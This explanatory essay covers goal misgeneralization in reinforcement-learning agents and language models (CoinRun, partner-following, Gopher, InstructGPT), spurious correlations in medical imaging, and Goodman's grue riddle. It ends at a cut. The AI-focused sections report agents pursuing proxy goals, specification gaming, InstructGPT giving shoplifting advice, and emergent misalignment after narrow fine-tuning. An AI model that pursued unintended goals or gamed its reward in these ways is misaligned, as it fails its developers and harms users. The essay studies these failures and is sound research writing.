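# Telling Spurious Correlations from Real Regularities When a Model Learns the Wrong Goal

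## How a model can do well in training and learn the wrong goal

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a model stays competent in new situations but acts as if it is pursuing a goal its developers did not intend, even though the training reward was correct. It usually starts when something in the training data correlates with success so regularly that relying on it works as well in training as doing what the developers meant. Before releasing a model, developers therefore have to judge which of the correlations it has learned are accidents of the training data and which are regularities it should rely on.

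### Training, reward and deployment

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Developers set this behaviour indirectly, by choosing a way to score it and running a procedure that gradually adjusts the parameters to raise the score. When a model is trained on examples, the score measures how closely its outputs match answers that people supplied, such as doctors' diagnoses for skin photographs. In reinforcement learning, the model, called an agent, acts in a setting such as a game or simulation and receives a number, the reward, when certain things happen. Training makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. The agent's policy is the resulting rule that links what it observes to what it does.

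A feature is a property of the input that the model detects and uses, such as a yellow disc on a game screen or snow in the background of a photograph. Two things are correlated when knowing one helps predict the other. Training relies on correlations, so if one feature produces the reward and another always accompanies it, a policy that responds to either will earn the same score.

Deployment is the use of a model outside training and testing. The situations it meets there seldom match the training situations exactly, and the difference between them is a distribution shift. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, describe what can then go wrong in general terms. Two settings of the same network's parameters can both score well on the training data and still give different outputs on new data. Which of them training arrives at depends partly on chance, for instance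 on the random values the parameters started from, and partly on the learner's inductive bias, meaning whatever makes it prefer one rule over others that fit the same data. (Nelson Goodman's invented predicate "grue", which fits every emerald examined so far as well as "green" does, is the philosophers' version of the problem.)

### The CoinRun experiment

The best-known demonstration, now an old one, comes from a simple video game. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used a network that took about 30 hours to train on one graphics processor. Every part of the failure is easy to see in this set-up.

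*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game CoinRun to measure how well agents handle levels they have not seen. A character starts at the far left of a level, and a single coin lies at the far right, with fixed and moving obstacles in between. Hitting an obstacle kills the character, and the coin is the only source of reward. A program generates the levels, so researchers can make as many different ones as they like.

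Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels, for 200 million time steps, with the coin always at the right-hand end next to a wall. They then tested the agents on levels where the coin was in a random place the character could reach. The agents were still as good at getting past enemies and obstacles, but they ran to the right-hand end and generally ignored the coin, picking it up only when it happened to be in the way. The training levels varied a great deal, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, so getting the coin and getting to the right-hand end required the same behaviour on every level.

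Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun*, and their agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A crude policy that only moved or jumped to the right, choosing among those moves at random, got it in 55.50%, only 3.63 percentage points less. Armstrong and colleagues thought it plausible that the gap came from the trained agent's skill at staying alive and not getting stuck. They also saw the agent jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it. Their baseline differs from the one Langosco and colleagues used, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable. Shah and colleagues tested the same point by making the coin invisible, and found that an agent trained with the coin at the end of the level earned nearly the same reward as when the coin was visible.

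Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed at random in varying percentages of the training levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure but did not eliminate it, and higher percentages reduced it further. Shah and colleagues instead let the coin appear anywhere in the rightmost 20% of a training level. Their agent then collected coins anywhere in a test level, and they describe the failure as prevented.

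A little variety in training is not always enough. In a maze game from the same 2021 experiments, agents learned to reach a piece of cheese in the upper right corner. Langosco and colleagues then placed the cheese at random within a small region around that corner, so the corner no longer perfectly predicted where the cheese was. The agents kept relying on the location instead of the cheese until the region was made quite large.

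Armstrong and colleagues tried to repair the failure after training. Their method, a proprietary algorithm from the company Aligned AI, compared unrewarded images from the new levels with the training data and produced two candidate reward functions, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end of the level. A person then picked the correct one. After further training on that reward function, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of test levels. An agent that pursued the average of the two candidates, with no human choice, got it in 65.42%. The person's choice supplied one bit of information that the original training levels did not contain.

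### Telling it apart from a wrong reward and from incompetence

The intended goal is the goal that the developers want the model to pursue, including in situations that training never covered. A proxy goal is a different goal that leads to nearly the same behaviour in training but to different behaviour in some other situations. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) states this idea formally. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a model trained with a correct reward remains capable in new situations but behaves there as if it were pursuing a proxy goal. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the term "goal-environment ambiguity" for the condition that makes this failure possible, in which two goals produce indistinguishable behaviour during training and different behaviour outside it.

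Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in a particular order in a three-dimensional world full of obstacles. The order changed between episodes, and the agent earned a reward for visiting the correct next sphere and a penalty for visiting a wrong one. In training, it sometimes had a partner, a scripted bot that knew the order and left partway through the episode. The agent learned to follow the partner and remember the route. When the researchers substituted a partner that always went to the wrong sphere, the agent followed it too, was penalised repeatedly, and did far worse than a policy that moved at random. The agent could observe its past rewards, so it had the information it needed to stop following the partner.

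The reward was correct here. Developers sometimes reward the wrong thing, and a model that exploits such a mistake is engaging in specification gaming, as Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) explain in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*. Langosco and colleagues point out that a model that exploits a faulty reward scores well on that reward, whereas a model whose goal has misgeneralized scores badly on the reward that trained it. The partner-following agent, for example, received negative scores.

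Learning the wrong goal is harder to distinguish from having a faulty training signal when that signal consists of human opinions. InstructGPT, an early language model that OpenAI trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on how to steal from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues list this only as a possible example of learning the wrong goal. Perhaps the model had learned to give informative answers and had seen few harmful requests in training. But OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness, so they may have preferred such answers, in which case the training signal was at fault.

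The partner-following agent was competent. To show what incompetence looks like, the researchers turned its view of the world upside down, and it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. That is also a failure to generalize, but no goal explains the agent's behavior. Skilfully pursuing the wrong goal was much worse than incompetence, because it earned heavy penalties, while standing still or moving at random would usually have earned a reward of 0 or 1.

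The problem also occurs outside reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave the language model Gopher ten worked examples of arithmetic expressions, each with exactly two unknown values that the model had to ask for. Given an expression with no unknowns, such as 6 + 2, the model tended to ask a needless question ("What's 6?") before answering. Asking first had been correct in all ten examples. Further training on one narrow subject, such as harmful advice, can also leave a language model misaligned across many others, a newer finding that *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) places in the same category.

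### What it means to say that a model has a goal

Here, saying that a model has a goal means that the goal predicts the model's behaviour in new situations well, without any claim about desires. Shah and colleagues base their version on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance". They define a model's behaviour as consistent with a goal if the model performs the corresponding task well, whether or not it represents that goal internally. Several goals can be consistent with the same behaviour in training, so good training performance doesn't show which one the model has learned.

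Langosco and colleagues made the idea mathematical by comparing two explanations of a path *τ* that a model takes through its environment. On the "agent" explanation, the model is pursuing some reward function *R*. On the "device" explanation, it follows a fixed rule *d* that links observations to actions without any aim. Each explanation gives the path a probability, averaged over the possible reward functions or rules according to how plausible they were beforehand (the weights *η*):

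$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d).$$

A policy has misgeneralized its goal if it earns little reward in the new environment and its paths are still, on average, more probable under the agent explanation than under the alternative. The researchers checked this on artificial paths across a 20-by-20 grid. The probability of being goal-directed was 0.9999 for paths that led reliably to the goal's old position and 0.067 for paths that wandered at random until they met a memorized route. The calculation soon becomes unmanageable in larger environments, as Langosco and colleagues acknowledge, so in practice researchers compare a few candidate goals by hand.

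They did so with CoinRun, where the agent's earlier behaviour fitted both "move right" and "move to the end wall". They made the wall permeable, and in all 114 cases where the agent reached it, the agent went straight through and kept going, as expected if its goal was "move right". The network also had a second output, the critic, which estimates how much reward lies ahead and is used to guide training. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, and the presence of the coin made no discernible difference to them. So even this small network did not have a single proxy goal throughout, since "move right" describes the agent's behaviour but the critic's estimates fit a different proxy.

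An explanation of what a model learned can also turn out to be wrong in its details. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, apparently following colour over shape. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* reports a retest of more than 1,000 agents, which traced the behaviour to a single colour channel of the image and found that changing only the random seed could change the preference.

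Even so, there is good evidence that goals in this sense predict behaviour. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) gave 108 maze-running agents choices between pairs of objects that had not appeared together in training. For each agent, they fitted one score per object to some of the choices. In 89.73% of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often, even though nothing in training had required the agents' preferences to be consistent. The mazes were deliberately simple, and the result may not carry over to large models.

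### The developer's question

Before releasing a model that did well in training, a developer may have a list of correlations that could explain its success. For each one, the developer has to decide whether the model should keep relying on it. That depends on two separate questions, whether the correlation will hold in new situations and whether it is the one the developers intended the model to learn. If the coin were at the right-hand end of every CoinRun level, both in training and afterwards, running right would never fail, but it would still not be the goal the developers had in mind.

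One mistake a model can make is to rely on an accidental pattern in its training data. Shah and colleagues collect several cases from image classification. A skin lesion classifier was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph had a ruler in it. A pneumonia detector was more likely to report the disease in chest X-rays from hospitals with sicker patients. In a deliberate test, researchers trained a classifier on photographs in which every wolf stood in snow, and it learned to detect snow.

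The opposite mistake is to train away a sound pattern, which is harder to notice because the model just gets worse at something it used to do well. Another of Shah and colleagues' agents shows how this could happen. It moved around a grid collecting apples, which earned reward, and shields, which earned none but protected it from monsters. Its training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always present. In test episodes of 200 steps, it kept gathering shields after the monsters were gone, and so collected fewer apples. Penalizing the agent for picking up shields would remove a habit that is right whenever monsters are present. Training on 100-step episodes, which included some time without monsters, corrected the behaviour without removing that habit. The partner-following agent also has a habit worth keeping, because following a partner who knows the way saves it a lot of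 searching. Its developers therefore suggested training it with a wider range of partners, so that it learns which ones to follow.

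## What it means to call a correlation spurious

Statisticians call a correlation spurious when neither variable causes the other and the link comes from chance or from something that affects both. Machine-learning researchers use the word more loosely, usually for any correlation they think a model should not rely on. The two uses often agree, but they differ in some of the cases that matter most to a developer, because some non-causal correlations are reliable and some causal ones are dangerous to act on.

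### Chance and common causes

The best-known example of a chance correlation comes from Yule (1926), *Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?*, which compared the Church of England's share of all marriages with the death rate for each year from 1866 to 1911. The correlation was 0.9512, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship, and by the usual test, the odds against such a result arising by chance were many millions to one. But the test assumes that each year's figure is independent of the previous year's, and both series had been falling fairly steadily for decades. Yule illustrated the problem with two identical waves a quarter of a cycle apart. Their correlation is zero over a full cycle but nearly always close to +1 or −1 over a short stretch. Yule expected a much longer record of marriages and deaths to show no appreciable correlation.

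Another source of spurious correlation is a common cause. Yule imagined an enthusiast who attributed both declines to the progress of science. Yule thought this absurd in that case, but shared influences are common. Pooling data can also create a correlation. In a passage reproduced on the lecture slide *Pearson's Shock*, the statistician Karl Pearson pointed out that two variables can be unrelated within each of several groups and still correlate once the groups are mixed. Pearson thought this "may properly be called spurious".

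Some correlations of this kind are nevertheless stable and useful. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2026) gives the example of night-time brightness and the tides. The phase of the moon affects both, and neither affects the other. According to NOAA's *What are spring and neap tides?*, the gap between high and low water is largest at full moon and new moon, when the sun, moon and Earth nearly line up, and smallest at half moon. Tides are therefore large on both the brightest and the darkest nights, and a model that had learned this nonlinear relationship could predict tides reasonably well from brightness.

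The marine midge *Clunio marinus* depends on the connection between moonlight and the tides. The adult lives for only a few hours and has to lay its eggs when the lowest part of the shore is exposed. In *How Light at Night Sets the Circalunar Clock in the Marine Midge*, Peralta, Feunteun and colleagues (2024) gave laboratory midges artificial moonlight at different hours of the night and found that its timing could shift the monthly rhythm in which the adults emerge. Moonlight helps midges on the shore emerge at the right tide, but the laboratory light doesn't predict the tide, because changing when a lamp is on has no effect on the sea.

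*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves, for a simple class of models, that relying on a spurious feature can improve performance when the new data resemble the training data. A developer who removed every non-causal correlation would give up accuracy, sometimes for no benefit.

### The standards researchers use

Current definitions vary a good deal. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026), which studies the memory of AI agents, uses the causal sense. *UNMASK* (2026) treats any attribute *a* as spurious if it changes the probability of a label *y*, that is, if *P*(*Y* = *y* | *A* = *a*) ≠ *P*(*Y* = *y*). Taken literally, that would include every useful feature. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) defines an attribute as spurious if it is "non-predictive" of the label and appears with more than one label. *Navigating Shortcuts,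 Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) objects that a spurious correlation can be perfect in the training data, as it was for the coin's position in CoinRun.

Bell and Wang studied how researchers justify calling a correlation spurious. They searched for papers on spurious correlations, spurious features and shortcuts, read 65 closely to develop a set of categories, and then applied them to another 222. A paper could fall into more than one category.

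| Standard | A model should use only correlations that… | Papers, out of 287 |
|---|---|---|
| Generalizability | hold in data it has not seen | 126 (44%) |
| Relevance | are relevant to the task | 104 (36%) |
| Harmfulness | are not socially or ethically harmful | 80 (28%) |
| Human-likeness | a person would use for the same task | 53 (18%) |
| Causal definition | reflect cause and effect | 12 (4%) |

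The percentages are rough because they depend on how the readers interpreted each paper's wording, but clearly only a minority of the papers use the textbook definition. One practical reason is that causation is usually tested by changing one variable and seeing whether the other changes, which isn't possible with most training data because they are a fixed record.

Bell and Wang criticize all four of the other standards, mainly because each depends on a decision that researchers tend to leave unstated. For generalizability, that decision is which new data the correlation has to hold in. No pattern holds in every possible dataset, a point related to the "no free lunch" theorems, and specifying a "natural" shift doesn't narrow the choice much. The new data could be photographs from another city or another continent, and a correlation might hold in one but not the other. Some researchers formally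 require a relationship to stay the same across several sources of data, but someone still has to choose the sources.

Relevance depends on the task. Researchers who work on image classification usually treat the object as relevant and the background as irrelevant. Bell and Wang give a counterexample from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. It is a photograph of a person holding up a fish, labelled "tench". ImageNet has no label for "angler" or "person", so only the fish counts as relevant, though the photographer probably thought the person mattered too. *Navigating Shortcuts* makes a similar point about a classifier that separates landbirds from waterbirds. The water behind the birds is a distraction if the task is to sort them by their bodies, but it is what the model should use if the task is to sort them by habitat.

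Judging correlations by human-likeness requires researchers to know how people do the task. They know only part of this, and much of their evidence comes from students in Western countries. Some of those students' results on visual perception differ substantially from results in other societies. Developers also often want a model to do better than people or to avoid their biases. The standard would also exclude predictive features that people cannot recognise, even reliable ones.

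Calling a correlation harmful requires a view about which harms count and how a model should represent the world. Minority groups are targets of online abuse, so mentions of them correlate with abuse, but a filter that uses this correlation will also block innocent posts containing words such as "gay" or "lesbian". Most nurses are women, and an image generator that draws nearly every nurse as a woman reflects that fact but also reinforces a stereotype.

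### Hospital markers and the asthma rule

The standards lead to the same conclusion about a well-known failure in medical imaging. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems, the National Institutes of Health and Mount Sinai. They measured the probability that the network would rank a random scan with pneumonia above a random scan without it, which is 0.5 for guessing. The network scored 0.931 on new scans from the same two systems but only 0.815 on scans from Indiana.

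Pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai scans (34.2%) than in the NIH scans (1.2%), so ranking the scans by hospital system alone scored 0.861. The network scored only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai scans and 0.733 on the NIH scans taken separately, which makes this an example of Pearson's mixing effect.

In the study, researchers trained a network, separate from their pneumonia detector, to identify which hospital system a scan came from. It was right for more than 99.9% of scans from the two main systems. Images from this network showed that the metal token technicians place on the patient to mark left and right was a strong clue to the hospital system, as were most other parts of the picture. People often retell the study as if the pneumonia detector had produced the finding about the token.

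Zech and colleagues found better evidence that the pneumonia detectors relied on which hospital a scan came from. They built five training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at Mount Sinai and at NIH. When the rate was 5% at both, the network scored 0.739 on new scans from those two systems and 0.732 on scans from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 on new scans from the two systems and 0.641 on the Indiana scans. The Indiana scans included only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the scores there are imprecise, but the gap with unequal rates is too large for that imprecision to explain.

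A marker of the hospital is spurious by any of these standards. It has nothing to do with lungs, it failed in Indiana, a radiologist would not diagnose from it, and relying on it could harm patients. It is also spurious in the statistical sense, because neither the token nor pneumonia causes the other.

They differ on a second medical case. In the mid-1990s, a project set out to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. One program learned the rule that asthma lowers the risk. Caruana, Lou and colleagues explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) that this was a true pattern in the data. Doctors usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that these patients died at a lower rate than the general population. Caruana adds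 in *Transparent ML* (2017) that people with asthma often seek care sooner.

Searching the data for accidental correlations would not have caught this rule, because asthma is medically relevant to pneumonia and arguably did lower mortality through the care it prompted. The pattern would also have held in a test on other patients who had received the same care. But a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit would send asthmatic patients home, where their risk is much higher without the treatment that had produced the pattern.

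The project's researchers decided not to use their neural networks on patients, although the networks scored 0.86 on one dataset, where logistic regression, a simpler method, scored 0.77. They could have corrected how the networks treated asthma, but they were worried that they could not tell what else the networks had learned. Caruana and colleagues later trained a more readable model on 9,847 of the patients and found the asthma pattern again. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, and they suspected that these two patterns had the same explanation as the asthma one.

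### Two questions and four combinations

The asthma rule is hard to classify because "spurious" is used for both of the developer's questions. Generalizability concerns whether a correlation will hold in deployment, while relevance, human-likeness and harmfulness mostly concern whether the developers meant the model to learn it. A correlation can meet both conditions, neither, or either one alone.

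| | The developers meant it | The developers did not mean it |
|---|---|---|
| **It holds in deployment** | Very fast breathing as a sign of danger in pneumonia | A portable scanner as a sign of pneumonia |
| **It does not hold in deployment** | Shared words as a sign that one sentence follows from another | A hospital's metal token as a sign of pneumonia |

The easy cases are fast breathing and the token. In Caruana and colleagues' model, the risk of death climbed quickly as breathing rose from 28 to 60 breaths a minute. The developers wanted the model to use this kind of evidence, and there is good medical reason to expect the pattern to hold elsewhere, but neither is true of the token.

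A correlation can hold widely and still be unwanted, as with portable scanners. Hospitals use them for patients who are too unstable to go to the radiology department, so portable scans may well show pneumonia more often at almost every hospital. A detector that raised its estimate for every portable scan could pass tests at many hospitals, but it would be of limited use to a doctor, who already knows which scanner took the picture. Zech and colleagues warn that such models "may even generalize well" and still have little clinical value.

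They describe a related risk with pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by inserting a chest tube. A model might learn to look for the tube, which is easier to see than the collapse. It would do well on scans of treated patients but miss people arriving at an emergency department, who do not have a tube yet. The developers never meant the model to look for tubes, and whether the correlation holds depends on where the hospital uses the model.

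The remaining combination is a correlation that the developers meant but that does not hold. It arises when a feature is needed for the right answer but is not enough to determine it. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) discusses the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. When two sentences share most of their words, the second often follows from the first. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the doctor", and replacing "actor" with "teacher" in the second sentence breaks the link. But "The doctor paid the actor" has the same main words and does not follow from the first sentence.

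Joshi and colleagues separate the two roles of a feature with two probabilities. Let *Y*(*X* = *x*) be the label an example would have if its feature *X* were set to *x*. The probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that changing the feature would change the label. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance that adding the feature to an example with a different label would produce label *y*:

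$$\mathrm{PN}=p\big(Y(X\neq x)\neq y \mid X=x,\;Y=y\big), \qquad \mathrm{PS}=p\big(Y(X=x)=y \mid X\neq x,\;Y\neq y\big).$$

A director's name in a film review scores low on both necessity and sufficiency, so a model that judges whether the review is favourable should ignore it. Shared words score high on necessity and low on sufficiency, so the model should use them together with the rest of the sentence. Joshi and colleagues define a feature's spuriousness as 1 − PS, where PS is the probability of sufficiency. They admit that, read strictly, this definition makes nearly every feature of language spurious, since context can change the effect of almost any word.

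In one test, the language model RoBERTa-large judged whether a second sentence followed from a first that contained all of its words. It was right for 99.9% of the pairs where the second sentence followed and 56.2% of those where it did not. On more ordinary pairs with high word overlap, it was right for 93.6% of those where the second sentence did not follow, so unfamiliar grammar may account for much of the failure. Removing features like word overlap altogether from a model's internal representation significantly reduced performance. A developer who saw only the 56.2% might well have removed such a feature even though the model needed it.

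Knowing where a correlation came from helps predict whether it will hold. *Navigating Shortcuts* distinguishes correlations that exist in the world from those introduced when people collect data. For example, waterbirds really do appear on water more often than landbirds. But if all the waterbird pictures in a dataset carry one photographer's signature, the link between signature and waterbirds will probably disappear when someone else takes the pictures. A real regularity can fail too, for example in a collection of landbirds photographed beside lakes, so a correlation's origin alone is not enough to predict whether it will hold.

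### How much depends on the developer's intent

Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness is "in the eye of the beholder" because it is rarely a property of the data and more often reflects what a developer or user wants. This is a fair account of whether a correlation is the one the developers intended, but a less convincing account of whether the correlation will hold. Developers choose where to deploy a model, but once they have specified the hospitals, the patients and how staff will use the output, whether the correlation holds there no longer depends on what anyone wants. The X-ray network did worse in Indiana regardless of its developers' intentions. Bell and Wang's objection to the generalizability standard, that researchers rarely specify the new data, also suggests this, because researchers could answer the objection by specifying the data.

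The reason for a correlation can still be hard to find. Zech and colleagues found that a network could tell Mount Sinai's emergency-department scans from its inpatient scans with 100% accuracy. They had to look through the images by hand to notice that the emergency department's scans were stored with light and dark reversed. *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (2025) recommends using clinical expertise to flag, in advance, variables that could not plausibly cause an outcome but may accompany it because of equipment or routine. This would probably catch a reversed image, but it might not catch asthma, because a clinician would expect asthma to matter.

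The specification also has to include what people will do with the predictions. The asthma pattern should hold, and is worth using, if a hospital wants to forecast deaths among patients who will receive the usual care. But the same correlation in the same data will fail if the hospital wants to decide who receives that care.

What the developers meant is only partly a matter of preference. The pneumonia project's aim was to find the patients who needed a hospital bed. Given that aim, it is a medical fact that the low death rate among asthmatic patients was a bad guide. The image generator's aim is unsettled, and its developers cannot use more data about nurses to decide whether they want pictures of the present workforce or of a more evenly mixed one.

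## Why the training data cannot choose between rules that fit it

Once developers have specified where and how they will use a model, whether a correlation will hold in that setting is a question of fact. They cannot answer it from the training data alone, however many examples the data contain, because for every rule that fits the data, another fits equally well and gives different answers elsewhere. The philosopher Nelson Goodman set out the best-known version of this problem in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). The no-free-lunch theorems, which computer scientists proved about learning algorithms in the 1990s, rest on much the same idea.

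### Green and grue

David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that past regularities do not by themselves justify predictions about the future. Goodman accepted this and raised a different problem. People treat only some patterns as projectible, meaning that the observed cases give reason to expect the same in unobserved cases. Goodman asked what distinguishes these patterns from the others when the same observations support both.

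Goodman's example uses an invented word, "grue". An object is grue if it is green and first examined before a set time, say the start of 2030, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the evidence equally well. But emeralds first examined from 2030 onwards should be green under the first rule and blue under the second. No stone changes colour in Goodman's version, as Scorzato (2025) points out in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*. Many retellings have each stone change colour at the set time, but the riddle is the same either way.

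The CoinRun agents were in a similar position, since "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" would both have fitted another million training levels of the same kind. A person can easily see the rival rule in that case, but Goodman's example shows that a rival always exists, even when nobody can think of a natural one.

### Why more data of the same kind does not help

Suppose that, before looking at any emeralds, someone considers the green rule 99 times as likely as the grue rule. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of data *D*, gives the new odds:

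$$\frac{P(\text{green}\mid D)}{P(\text{grue}\mid D)}=\frac{P(\text{green})}{P(\text{grue})}\times\frac{P(D\mid\text{green})}{P(D\mid\text{grue})}.$$

Both rules imply that every emerald examined before 2030 will be green, so the last fraction is 1. The odds start at 99 to 1 and stay there after ten emeralds or ten million.

This person can still learn something from the observations. Suppose the person also considers the hypothesis that each emerald is green or blue at random, with equal chances, and starts by giving it a probability of 50%, the green rule 49.5% and the grue rule 0.5%. After ten green emeralds, the probability of the random hypothesis has fallen to about 0.1%, while the green rule has risen to 98.9% and the grue rule to 1.0%. Both rules have nearly doubled in probability, but the green rule is still 99 times as probable as the grue rule, just as it was at the start.

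A single emerald first examined after the set time can help decide between the green rule and the grue rule. If it is green and there is no chance of a mistake, the grue rule is false. If observers misjudge the colour one time in a hundred and the odds start at 99 to 1 in favour of the green rule, a green emerald raises them to 9,801 to 1 and a blue one lowers them to 1 to 1.

The same calculation applies to both of the developer's questions. Developers need a case in which the rival rules predict different things to learn whether a correlation will hold, and one in which the rival goals call for different behaviour to teach a model which goal they meant. When teaching a goal, unlike Goodman's emerald-watchers, they can often say what they want in such a case without waiting for it to happen, as the person who chose between two candidate reward functions for the CoinRun agent did.

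Without such a case, any preference for the green rule has to come from the starting odds. Almost everyone would start with odds heavily in favour of green, but it is hard to justify those odds with an argument that would not equally support someone who started at 99 to 1 in favour of grue.

### Banning dates

Goodman argued that "grue" cannot be ruled out for mentioning a date, because which predicates refer to time depends on the vocabulary one starts with. His companion word, "bleen", applies to objects that are blue and first examined before a set date, here 2030, or green and not examined before then. In ordinary English, both words need a date in their definitions. But in a language where "grue" and "bleen" were the basic colour words, speakers would have to define a green object as one that is grue if first examined before 2030 and bleen otherwise. They could then object that "green"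 mentions a date.

A ban would also exclude some good rules that involve dates, such as the rule that influenza rises each winter. And it would allow bad rules that switch at something other than a date, since a grue-like rule can use any difference between the cases already seen and the rest. "Green if mined in South America, otherwise blue" would fit a collection of South American emeralds, and a diagnostic model could follow one rule for scans from the hospitals in its training data and another for scans from everywhere else.

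Another early suggestion was that nobody can observe whether something is grue. Scorzato rejects this, since a colour detector and a clock are enough.

### Simplicity and the choice of language

Which rule is shorter depends on the language used to state it. Most people would say the green rule is simpler, and it is shorter in English. In the language of grue and bleen, "all emeralds are green" becomes "all emeralds are grue if first examined before 2030 and bleen otherwise", while the grue rule is just "all emeralds are grue".

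The same trick works on any theory. Scorzato describes an extreme version, in which someone defines a new symbol, Ξ, so that the whole theory becomes the single equation Ξ = 0. Counting the kinds of thing that a theory assumes does not help, because one can define a new kind that is the union of all the others. Kolmogorov complexity, the standard mathematical measure, does not help either. It is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given description, but that length depends on the programming language, and for any theory there is some language in which the program is trivial.

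The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thinks that this matters less than it seems to. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, compares the speakers of the grue language to programmers whose language has no multiplication, only a built-in function *F*(*x*, *y*) = 17*x* − *y* − *x*² + 2*xy*. A sensible programmer would write multiplication in terms of *F* once and never think about *F* again. Speakers of the grue language could likewise define "green" once and then use the word freely. Write κ for the length of the shortest description of a rule *h* in a given language. For two languages that differ only in vocabulary, there is usually a fixed number *c* such that

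$$\kappa_{L_1}(h)\le \kappa_{L_2}(h)+c$$

for every rule *h*. In other cases the description may grow by a constant multiple, or at most by a polynomial factor (a fixed power of the original length). What vocabulary cannot do is turn rules whose length grows slowly with the size of the problem into rules whose length grows exponentially. That takes a real difference in what the languages can express, as between a physicist who can use differential equations and one who has to keep enormous tables of their solutions. Aaronson therefore calls grue a "small-*n* effect", one that fades as learning problems become larger and more complicated.

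This is a good reason not to conclude that simplicity is just a matter of taste. If one rule takes a page to write down and its rival takes a library, no ordinary change of vocabulary will reverse the comparison. But the argument is weakest for the choice Goodman described, because green and grue differ by only a few words and the constant *c* can easily be larger than that. Aaronson accepts that vocabulary could matter for predicting the colour of emeralds and does not claim to have solved the riddle. He thinks no analysis of language will settle why green goes with "the grain of the world" and grue goes against it, because that is a question about the world.

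Aaronson also explains why short descriptions help a learner at all. Suppose that a learner considers a fixed set of rules, one of which is correct. A rule that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of cases has a chance of less than (1 − ε)^*m* of agreeing with *m* randomly drawn examples. If there are |*H*| rules altogether, the chance δ that any such bad rule survives is at most

$$\delta\le |H|\,(1-\varepsilon)^m.$$

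With a million rules and an error threshold of 1%, about 1,840 examples bring this chance below 1%. Only a small number of rules can have short descriptions, so if the learner considers only those, fewer bad rules fit the examples by luck. The calculation assumes that the learner's later cases come from the same distribution as the examples, which Aaronson considers the most serious drawback of this kind of theorem. This assumption matters for grue because the examples all date from before 2030, and the grue rule is never wrong on cases like those. It therefore does not count as a bad rule, and no number of examples is likely to remove it.

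Developers also have reason to be careful with simplicity because a preference for simple rules does not automatically favour the rule they meant. Grue looks more complicated than green to everyone who speaks an ordinary language, but a proxy goal need not look more complicated than the intended one. "Go right" is at least as short as "get the coin". Whether and how strongly networks prefer simple rules is a matter for experiment.

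### Entrenchment

Goodman's answer was to look at how people have used the words. They have successfully projected "green" many times, extending it from observed cases to new ones, but have hardly ever projected "grue". Goodman called a predicate with a long record of successful projection "entrenched". He argued that when two rules fit the evidence equally well but conflict about new cases, people should project the one whose predicates are better entrenched.

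Some philosophers object that this merely describes human habits. Scorzato replies that Goodman was looking for an accurate description in the form of a general rule, and that the real problem is that entrenchment doesn't provide one. To count past uses, we have to decide when two uses involve the same hypothesis, but the same sentence can imply different things when combined with different background assumptions. We also have to decide how much weight to give each success. It is not obvious how to compare a home experiment repeated thousands of times a day with one experiment at the physics laboratory CERN that took twenty years to prepare.

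Even when the count is clear, choosing by entrenchment can give the wrong answer. An old theory patched with many special exceptions uses more entrenched ideas than a new theory that is simple and accurate, yet scientists would choose the new one. The term "quark", for example, had no record of past use when physicists introduced it.

Another problem with applying Goodman's answer to machine learning is that entrenchment comes from a community's past use of its language, and a network that starts from random parameters has no such past. Entrenchment can help developers list the rules a model might have learned, because they will naturally list those they have words for, but it gives them no reason to expect that the model has learned one of those. W. V. Quine looked for an answer outside language, in natural kinds, which are groupings that reflect the structure of the world.

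### Tying simplicity to measurement

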